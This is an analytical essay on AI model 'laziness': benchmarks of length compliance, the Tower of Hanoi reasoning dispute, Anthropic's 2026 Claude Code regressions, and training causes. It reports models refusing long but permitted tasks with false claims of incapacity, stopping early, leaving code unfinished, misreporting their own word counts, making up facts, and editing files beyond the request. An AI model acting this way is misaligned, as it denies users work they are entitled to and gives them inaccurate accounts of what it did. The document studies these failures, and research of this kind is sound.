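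Zhang and colleagues released LIFEBench, their test of length instructions, in May 2025. It has 360 tasks in English and Chinese: 120 questions, 40 long texts to summarise, 80 reasoning problems and 120 creative writing prompts. They combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192, and with three instructions: write exactly, at most or at least that many words. They gave the resulting 10,800 requests to 26 models.

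The length deviation measures how far an answer is from the requested length:

LD = (words written − words requested) / words requested

For requests for an exact length, a formula turns the deviation into a length score between 0 and 100:

LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) otherwise

Suppose a user asks for 1,000 words and gets 326. Then

LD = (326 − 1,000) / 1,000 = −0.674

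LS = 100 × e^(5 × −0.674) = 100 × e^(−3.37) ≈ 3.4

An answer 674 words too long would score 26. Zhang and colleagues penalise extra words less than missing ones because the user can delete the extra words. The score drops quickly even for small shortfalls. An answer of 900 words scores 61 and one of 500 words scores 8, so a low score doesn't always mean that most of the answer is missing.

On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. Most models handled short requests reasonably well and got much worse as the requests grew. The published deviations can be turned back into word counts, which show the pattern more clearly than the scores. These are average lengths for the English tasks, rounded to the nearest hundred:

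| Words requested | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 2,048 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,300 | 3,200 |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,000 words whether the user asked for 1,000 or 8,000. Claude's answers grew with the requested length but fell further short of it. o3-mini wrote about 4,300 words when asked for 4,096, but only 1,600 when asked for twice as many. The tasks were the same, so o3-mini could have written much more than 1,600 words.

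### The 326-word essay

The 326-word essay in the example comes from Ma and Liu, who had asked GPT-4o for 1,000 words. When they added an instruction to be thorough, GPT-4o wrote 988 words, and the essay's score on the LIFEBench scale rose from 3 to 94.

LIFEBench gives a reason to doubt that 326 words is typical of GPT-4o. On its English tasks, GPT-4o averaged about 950 words when asked for exactly 1,024, without any instruction to be thorough. Zhang and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.8, close to the one Ma and Liu used only for their long essay, so the added instruction may have contributed less to that essay's length than it seems. The two studies also used different tasks and wording, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, so this comparison can't show that temperature was responsible.

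Separating the effect of temperature from that of the instruction would take four conditions, each temperature with and without the instruction, and Ma and Liu ran only two of them. They conclude that laziness is "pervasive" from only three prompts and a results table with five pairs of answers. The prompt for the list of challenges in AI alignment did not specify a length, so its word counts are weak evidence about compliance.

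Missing parts may be a bigger problem than missing words. *LongWeave* (2025), another test of long answers, classified the models' failures by type. Models carried out only some of their instructions in 30.4% of the cases, while problems with length made up 12.4%. Ma and Liu cite an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all of ten simultaneous instructions only about 15% of the time. If a model had a 90% chance of following each instruction, and the chances were independent, it would follow all ten with probability

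0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A long request often contains many instructions, so a model can be fairly reliable on each one and still usually leave something out. According to Ma and Liu, Harada and colleagues doubled the success rate by having the model check its answer against the instructions and correct it. That suggests the model was able to fix many of the omissions.

### Refusals and real limits

Some models refused LIFEBench's longest requests. Zhang and colleagues analyse two "lazy strategies". In a direct refusal, the model writes almost none of the requested text. For example, o3-mini apologised and wrote that it wouldn't "be able to produce an output that long". In a refusal with an attempt, the model claims that it can't write the whole text but supplies a summary, an outline or the opening. When asked for an 8,192-word story, o1-mini wrote that the length exceeded the capacity of a single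 response, then began the story.

Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "exceeds the capacity" and "platform limitations". They counted an answer with one of these phrases as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and otherwise as a refusal with an attempt. Both kinds of refusal were negligible for requests of up to 1,024 words and stayed under 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words the average rate passed 10%, and the rate for o1-mini and o3-mini was close to 50%.

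This method misses any answer that stops early without an apology, and such answers must have been common. When asked for 8,192 words in English, half of the models wrote less than half that length on average, and the refusals were far too few to account for this. The method could also wrongly count a complete story as a refusal if a character says "I'm sorry".

To separate laziness from real limits, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether token limits explained the short answers. They asked for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as the model's maximum output allowed if that was less. Only the Claude and Qwen models reached the target, even when counting just the longest tenth of each model's answers. Most of the others stopped far below their token limits, so those limits can't explain why. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have an inherent limitation in writing long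 texts. But a model that could write more and didn't would also stop below its limit, so this result doesn't separate inability from low effort.

Their argument about refusals is better, at least for o3-mini. They argue that o3-mini and o1-mini refused most often despite being better than other models at long answers, so inability is unlikely to be the reason. For exact lengths, o3-mini did have the best score, but o1-mini scored 48.3, slightly below GPT-4o's 49.1.

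### Losing count

A model could also stop early because it overestimates how much it has written. When Zhang and colleagues had models add a word count to the end of their answers, the counts tended to be too high for long answers and too low for short ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, gave the requested length as its word count even when its answer was longer or shorter.

Reasoning helps models meet a requested length when the text is very short. When asked for a 16-word story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet numbered every word of its drafts in its reasoning, found that two of them had only 15 words, and revised until the count was right. This doesn't work for an answer of several thousand words, where models rarely keep an accurate count.

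Several of the same researchers later tried to fix the problem through training. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small models for writing the requested number of words and also trained them to count the words in their own answers. Scores on three length tests rose by about 21 points on average. Rewarding length alone came within 4.6 points of this, so most of the gain did not depend on the counting practice. Poor counting therefore seems to be part of the problem, but probably not the main part.

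### Preventing an early end

A direct way to test whether a model can write more is to stop it from ending its answer. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. They first asked a range of models for texts of 100 sections totalling about 20,000 words, and repeated each request five times.

All the models fell far short of the requested length. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 959 words and seven sections, and their length varied by about a third of the average from run to run. Some models stopped partway and added a friendly closing remark. Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one.

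Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 176 words, with a standard deviation of about three, and wrote two sections every time. This was almost certainly not a fixed limit, since the same model scored 80.7 out of 100 on another test of long writing that He and colleagues report. Repeating a request is usually a good way to check for chance, but here it would only have wrongly suggested such a limit.

He and colleagues then changed how the software chose Qwen's tokens. They set the probability of the end marker to zero until the model had reached the last section, and blocked closing remarks such as "I hope these...". When a section was long enough, they also raised the probability of the next section's title. The average length of Qwen's output rose from 445 words to 15,651. Another language model rated the quality of the stories at 86.7%, the same as before.

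So Qwen could write far more than it normally did, without an obvious loss of quality. But the section titles gave it some help with the structure, and few users could make these changes themselves. The result is evidence of what the model can do under special conditions. It doesn't count as low effort, because low effort is defined by ordinary conditions.

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a gentler method on the same Qwen model. They trained a second model to predict how many tokens remained in an answer, and used its predictions to favour tokens that led towards the requested length. On a version of LIFEBench that counted tokens instead of words, Qwen's score for exact lengths rose from 30.9 to 64.8. GPT-4o scored 35.5 without this method.

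Most of these results come from older models, and newer ones seem more likely to write too much. For *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, models had to write briefs of no more than 3,000 words:

| Model, at medium effort unless noted | Average words | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (default effort) | 4,701 | 23 of 30 |
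| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,111 | 0 of 30 |

Without the limit, GPT-5.4 averaged 5,898 words, so the instruction shortened its briefs. The reasoning effort setting usually made less difference than the limit did. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,260 words at low effort and 2,375 at high, though Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 1,584 to 2,321. These figures make it unlikely that current models are stuck at 1,000 words, as GPT-4o seemed to be. But a short answer can meet an upper limit more easily than an exact target, and a word count doesn't show whether a brief left anything out.

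### The Tower of Hanoi

Some long answers have to be correct at every step, which makes it harder to tell an early stop from a lack of ability. A dispute about this began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

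The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Let M(n) be the smallest number of moves for n disks. The largest disk can't move to the third peg until the other n − 1 disks are all on the second peg. Getting them there takes at least M(n − 1) moves. Moving the largest disk takes one more, and putting the others back on top of it takes another M(n − 1). So

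M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Adding 1 to both sides shows the pattern:

M(n) + 1 = 2 × (M(n − 1) + 1)

The quantity M(n) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with every disk, so it equals 2^n, and

M(n) = 2^n − 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The method is the same for any number of disks, but the list of moves soon becomes very long.

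Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond a certain size. At first the models reasoned more as the puzzle grew, but they reasoned less as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had used only a small part of their token allowance. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning. It could also be a sign of low effort, since the models wrote less on puzzles that needed more reasoning.

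When the prompt gave the models the solution method, they still failed at about the same puzzle size, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle with checkers. This suggests that their main difficulty was carrying out the steps rather than finding the method.

### Lawsen's reply

Within days, Alex Lawsen published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the models had cut their answers short rather than failed to reason. An X user had repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, and a model had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic grader would mark that answer wrong, just as it would if the model did not know how to continue.

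Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,200 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 328,000 |

A complete list for 13 disks cannot fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, so it was unfair to count those puzzles as failures of reasoning. But a list for eight disks takes only about 4% of the limit. Lawsen's first version had put the limit much lower, at six or seven disks, because it assumed that models had to write out the full list at every step of their reasoning. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected this and acknowledged that the collapse came well before the real limit. The revised argument is that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

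Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. The programs show that the models could produce the method, but not that they could write out every move without mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi is also such a common programming exercise that a model may have memorized the code.

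The clearest error Lawsen found was in another puzzle, River Crossing. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution. The study included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

### Early stops or wrong moves?

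Shojaee and colleagues answered the criticism in a revised version that removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because most of the failures happened on smaller puzzles. In River Crossing, models were already failing with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves and is short enough to write out in full.

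They also looked at where the lists went wrong. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten it came within the first 100 of 1,023. If a model had followed the method correctly and then stopped to save space, its list would be incomplete but would contain no illegal moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a mistake in which a small Qwen model started a seven-disk puzzle correctly, made an illegal move at step 23 and continued. At step 63 it stated that all the disks had arrived, but 63 is the number of moves needed for six disks, and seven need 127.

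Long lists also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy would fall even if every move were equally reliable. If each move is correct with probability p, a list of M moves is entirely correct with probability p^M. Suppose that Claude's nearly perfect result with five disks means 97%. At the same error rate, its accuracy with eight disks would be

0.97^(255 / 31) ≈ 0.78

Almost all the solutions in Claude's reasoning were wrong for puzzles with eight or more disks. Mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew, so the length of the list alone does not explain the collapse.

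The random choice of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, and it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

### Solving the puzzle a few moves at a time

If models fail because the full list is too long, they should do better when asked for only a small part of it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a few moves at a time and began each new request from the position the model had reached. They did this ten times for each number of disks from three to ten.

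Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is good evidence against the idea that models fail only because they avoid writing long lists. It isn't conclusive, because one wrong move in any request still made the whole attempt fail, and starting from the middle of a puzzle may be harder than continuing a pattern. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could also be as high as about 26% even if all ten fail.

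The researchers also had two copies of Gemini take turns and discuss the puzzle. This went worse, and they failed on puzzles with as few as four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution. They also kept using many tokens on puzzles they never solved, so more output did not by itself lead to success.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which take up to 200 moves. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Long answers were therefore not a problem in themselves, and a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty.

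### What was left of each claim

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, and the revised Apple study left both out. Lawsen's broader claim, that the models failed because of limits on answer length and not because of their reasoning, did not hold up. Some models do cut long lists short, but that doesn't explain the early mistakes or the failures on 11-move puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues showed that the models of early 2025 often could not carry out a long procedure reliably, even when they had the instructions. Their evidence for a fundamental barrier was much weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the small River Crossing puzzles that the models in the Apple study had failed, so at least some of the limits were specific to particular models.

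The shrinking amount of reasoning is still the most likely sign of low effort in these experiments. Raising the reasoning effort setting could test this by showing whether the model then solves the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues ran o3-mini at medium and high effort, and its accuracy collapsed at both. Its reasoning also became shorter near the collapse at both settings, so the higher setting did not show what would have happened if o3-mini had kept reasoning longer.

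## Claude Code in spring 2026

Researchers can choose a reasoning effort setting for each experiment, but most users keep the developer's default. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered this default in Claude Code, its coding tool. Over the following weeks users complained of careless and unfinished work. A senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

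OpenAI never explained the similar complaints of 2023, but Anthropic did publish an explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traces the problems to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
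| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

All three changes were in the software around the models. They affected users of Claude Code and two related products, but not developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

### What the effort setting changes

Claude Code works in a loop. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool that opens a file or runs a test, reads the result, and continues until it ends its turn. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the effort setting affects this whole loop, not just the reasoning. At a higher level, the model tends to read more files, check more of its work and get further before it returns to the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to look for it.

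Claude Code sends the effort level to the model along with the request. Anthropic trained its models to behave differently at each level, so the level works much like an instruction about how thorough to be and does not fix the number of tokens. In an illustration by Hallie, the same prompt takes about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but a model that finds a bug at the first step of its plan can skip the remaining steps at any level. The only hard limit is a separate cap on output, which cuts off the response even if it is unfinished.

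The extra work makes users wait longer and reach their usage limits sooner. How much they gain depends on the task. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and roughly 31% at the maximum, according to Critical Insights. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, found no gain in a much smaller test. A mid-tier model fixed code with eight planted faults and solved ten mathematics and counting problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort made the model slower, by about half on the code and a third on the problems. The tasks were too easy to show a benefit, as Saxton acknowledges.

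Too much effort can also make an answer worse. According to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, a model may reach the right answer, keep checking it and then abandon it.

### A lower default

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and set Claude Code to run it at high effort. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, but it greatly shortened waits and made users' usage limits last longer. Anthropic made medium effort the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box in the product.

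Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to see, with notices at startup and a new selector, but most users stayed on medium. Some had missed the announcement. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned about the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

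This is a clear case of low effort. The model had not changed, and a user could get more thorough work by adjusting one ordinary setting. Anthropic also knew the change would cause the shortfall, because it had measured it beforehand.

A slight loss on average can still be a large one for some users. Suppose that medium effort works as well as high effort on 90% of tasks, but lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points on the hardest 10%. The average loss is then

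0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 points

Someone who uses Claude Code only for hard tasks would see the full 20 points. The numbers are invented, but they show how Anthropic's tests and its users' complaints could both have been accurate.

### Reasoning that disappeared

With the caching bug, the model could reason as much as before but lost the results. Claude Code normally keeps a model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can read, at each later step, why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, to make the next request faster and cheaper. If the user is away long enough, the system discards that copy and must process the whole conversation again.

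On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the text it had to process when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It was supposed to remove the old reasoning once and then keep all new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it removed reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block.

Suppose a model reads two files and reasons that it must not rename a function, because a third file depends on it. A few turns later, the model can still see that it opened the files, but not why it should leave the function alone. It may then rename the function or read the files again. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current piece of work. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

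From the outside, this looked like carelessness, and it fits the definition of low effort because the same model would have done better in a new session. But a higher effort setting would not have fixed it, because Claude Code would have deleted any extra reasoning too.

The bug probably also explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic says it believes this but does not claim to have established it. A cache only helps if the stored text matches the new request, and each deletion changed the text. In a session with 100,000 tokens of history, a new message of 1,000 tokens would normally require processing only those 1,000 from scratch. After a deletion near the start, almost all 101,000 could need processing from scratch.

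Only sessions that had been idle for an hour could trigger the bug. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but such sessions were ordinary for some users. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

### An instruction to write less

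Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write a lot. Anthropic links this to better results on hard problems, but the extra text also uses more tokens. To shorten the output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The line also limited final responses to 100 words, and only this second limit had the exception "unless the task requires more detail".

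Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

When a developer runs many evaluations, one of them may show a small drop by chance. Chance is less likely when two models show the drop, but both results came from the same evaluation. Detecting a 3% drop reliably takes many test items, and Anthropic does not publish the number of tasks or repeated runs. The line also caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have done less harm in a different prompt.

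Anthropic does not explain why a limit on words made the code worse, and the published result fits two possible explanations. The text between tool calls may help the model write better code. For example, a model that writes "the test fails because the date is in the wrong format" can use that sentence when it writes the next edit. Or the model may have treated a request for short messages as a request for less work in general.

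The timing also confounded comparisons between models, because the line took effect the day Opus 4.7 was released. Anyone who compared the new model with Opus 4.6 from a week earlier was comparing two system prompts as well.

### Why Anthropic took so long to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating in early March but did not publish its findings until 23 April. At first it could not tell the reports apart from ordinary complaints. The three changes began on different dates and affected different users, so people described different symptoms. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code initially reproduced them.

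The caching bug was especially hard to reproduce. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Many Anthropic employees were using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested public versions. They needed more than a week to find the cause.

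Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss from the lower default, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* therefore goes too far in concluding that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. The tests did miss the loss from the brevity line. The caching bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which a benchmark run is unlikely to include unless the evaluator plans for it.

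### What one team's logs showed

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic came from Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director, who in early April published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. The average number of files or passages Claude read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which relays a report by The Register. Laurenzo's team also ran a script that flagged attempts to stop early, ask for permission or avoid responsibility for a problem. It recorded none before 8 March and an average of ten a day from then until the end of the month.

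These changes fit the lower default, which began on 4 March, better than the caching bug, which came more than two weeks after the flags began. But the logs cover only one team's work, and its tasks may have changed, although Laurenzo described them as very consistent. The earlier count of zero would also be weak evidence if the team only started using the script around 8 March.

Laurenzo also estimated that Claude's reasoning depth had dropped by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's report. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, gave two answers. One was that Claude Code had stopped showing or storing the reasoning by default, so an analysis of saved sessions would miss reasoning the model was still doing. This could distort a measure of reasoning, but it can't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing, since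 reading a file is a tool call, not hidden reasoning.

The other answer was that Anthropic had made two changes that would have reduced reasoning. One was the medium default, which Cherny dates to 3 March, too late to explain a drop in February. The other was "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and in which the model sets how much it reasons at each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. Cherny wrote that this tends to work better overall.

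Later evidence suggested that adaptive thinking sometimes went wrong. Users sent in five sessions with poor results, and Cherny found that all had run at high effort, so the lower default had not caused them. In the turns where Claude had made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user then reported a huge improvement, but another soon got similarly poor results again.

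Users picked these five sessions because they had gone badly, so the sessions can't show how common this was. Turns without reasoning may also have differed in other ways from the turns that went well. But the missing reasoning is a plausible fourth cause, and Anthropic's April report does not mention it. It could help explain why complaints continued between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three known faults was present in the latest version of Claude Code. Some of those users may have been describing earlier weeks or running an older version.

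### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose, to cut costs or to free up computers for Mythos, a more powerful model it was then testing. Anthropic confirmed to Axios that it had lowered the default effort, but denied that computing limits or Mythos were the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had attributed the change to users' complaints about token use. Anthropic declined to answer Fortune's detailed questions on the record.

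The suspicion was reasonable. Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links the changes to a shortage of computing power across the industry. Medium effort uses fewer tokens, so it would have saved Anthropic computing power. The public evidence does not show whether this saving influenced the decision.

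The caching bug is poor evidence of a plan to save money, because it made Anthropic process more text. The motive for the feature behind it is more open to dispute. Cherny explained that, in an extreme case, a user who returned to a session of 900,000 tokens would use up a large part of their usage limit with one message. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real aim was to cut Anthropic's own costs for idle sessions. Both could be true, since the deletion would save tokens for the user and computing power for the company.

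Another user claimed that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April. This user wrote a script that countered them before every edit, and found that Claude's work improved. The improvement is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation. The script addressed five problems at once, and other requests for concise writing could have stayed in the prompt after Anthropic removed the word limits.

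Users also considered whether they had just grown used to Claude and were noticing its faults more. That may have added to the complaints, but it does not fully explain them, given the three confirmed changes.

### Effort settings since April

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, said in *Field Guide to Fable* that the team had also removed 80% of that prompt by the summer. Shihipar explained that instructions that help one generation of models can hold back the next.

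The April changes raised Claude Code's default effort to "xhigh", a new level between high and the maximum, for Opus 4.7 and to high for all other models. According to claudefa.st, Opus 4.7 defaulted to xhigh in Claude Code but to high through the API in July 2026, so two people using it with default settings could get different amounts of work. Defaults may also vary by customer. In April, while medium was still the general default, Cherny wrote that Anthropic would test a high default for its Teams and Enterprise customers.

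When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, it promoted the effort setting as a way for businesses to control their bills (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between*). Users soon argued about whether more effort was worth paying for. One widely shared Reddit post claimed that Opus 5's coding scores fell at settings above high. The software vendor Latitude tested this and found that scores rose with effort, but only when the model couldn't run the tests for its code. When the model failed, it had usually identified the bug correctly but then broken something else by rewriting a file it hadn't been asked to change. A model that can run tests can catch such mistakes at any effort level.

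Lower effort still leads to unfinished work in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, warns developers that the model sometimes ends its turn by listing what remains or offering to continue, more often at low and medium effort. It suggests adding an instruction to finish the whole task. Effort barely changes the length of this model's replies, so a user can't tell from a reply's length how much work went into it.

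Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that a company can lower the quality of a model it hosts through a control that its customers cannot read, without any fault or bad intent. In March, customers could see and change the effort level, but they had no such control over the deletion of reasoning. Maier's argument shows that a hidden reduction is possible, not that Anthropic has made one since April.

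Seeing the effort level only partly protects users, because the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic advises developers to repeat their tests when they switch to Fable 5.2, even if they keep the same setting.

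## Why a capable model does less than it can

The cases so far have at least five possible causes: short training examples, rewards and penalties for length, imitation of human text, instructions and output formats, and limits on reasoning. The best evidence for any of them is an experiment that changes only that cause and finds that the amount of work the model does changes too. Several have such evidence, though often from a different model than the one users complained about.

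### Short examples in training

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example requests paired with good answers. If nearly all of those answers are short, the model may learn to stop at about the same length whatever the user asks for.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, tested this with GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They took 180,000 training examples and made three smaller sets by removing the longest answers. Then they trained a model on each set and asked it for texts of up to 4,000 words:

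| Longest answer allowed in training | Examples kept | Longest output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two sets differ by only about 3,400 examples, but including those examples doubled the longest output.

Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training data. On requests for at least 4,000 words, GLM-4-9B's score for meeting the requested length rose from 0 to 80.3 out of 100. On requests for under 500 words, it stayed at about 84. The model had already been trained on much longer texts in pre-training, so the new examples probably worked mainly by bringing out an ability it already had.

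Training on long examples did not always help. Another version of the model was trained on 6,000 long texts from pre-training data, each paired with a request that a language model had written to fit it, and it still scored 0 on the longest requests. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and requests that didn't resemble those of real users.

GPT-4o wrote the successful examples after being instructed to plan each text and then write it one paragraph at a time. This method raised its score on the longest requests from 5.6 to 86.8 without retraining. GPT-4o could therefore write long texts in pieces, though it rarely wrote one in a single answer. A shortage of long training examples would explain this, and also why GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words in LIFEBench even when asked for 8,000. OpenAI has not published its fine-tuning data, however, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed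 for GPT-4o.

The limit was still common several months later. *WritingBench* (2025) found that most models stopped at around 3,000 tokens and that LongWriter was one of two exceptions. Zhang and colleagues found that the LongWriter versions of Llama and GLM scored 22 and 32 points higher than the originals on requests for 8,192 words. But across all ten lengths, the Llama version scored 31.9 and the ordinary chat model scored 38.1, so the LongWriter version must have scored lower at some of the shorter lengths.

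Placeholders in code also become more common as the code gets longer. *LLMigrate* (2025) had GPT-4o translate parts of the Linux kernel from C to Rust. GPT-4o left out substantial code in 1.67% of translations under 200 lines and 47.4% of those around 700 lines. Short training examples could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that makes a long answer harder to finish.

### Rewards and penalties for length

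In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to get high scores from the reward model. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores. In an experiment reported in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), this training raised the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

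Preference training by itself therefore seems more likely to cause padding than missing work. The risk of missing work comes from the penalties developers add to shorten answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. The penalty cut the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model expressed more confidence. The same training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly moved, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to forgotten facts.

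Li, Lou and colleagues also compared ways to shorten the reasoning of models that they rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. MATH500 is the easier of these two tests:

| Length control in training | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 5,788 | 41.0 | 12,885 |
| Weak penalty | 76.0 | 1,349 | 41.4 | 9,544 |
| Strong penalty | 60.5 | 1,265 | 41.3 | 10,412 |
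| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 86.5 | 1,438 | 32.5 | 3,419 |
| Their own method | 88.7 | 2,405 | 44.0 | 8,760 |

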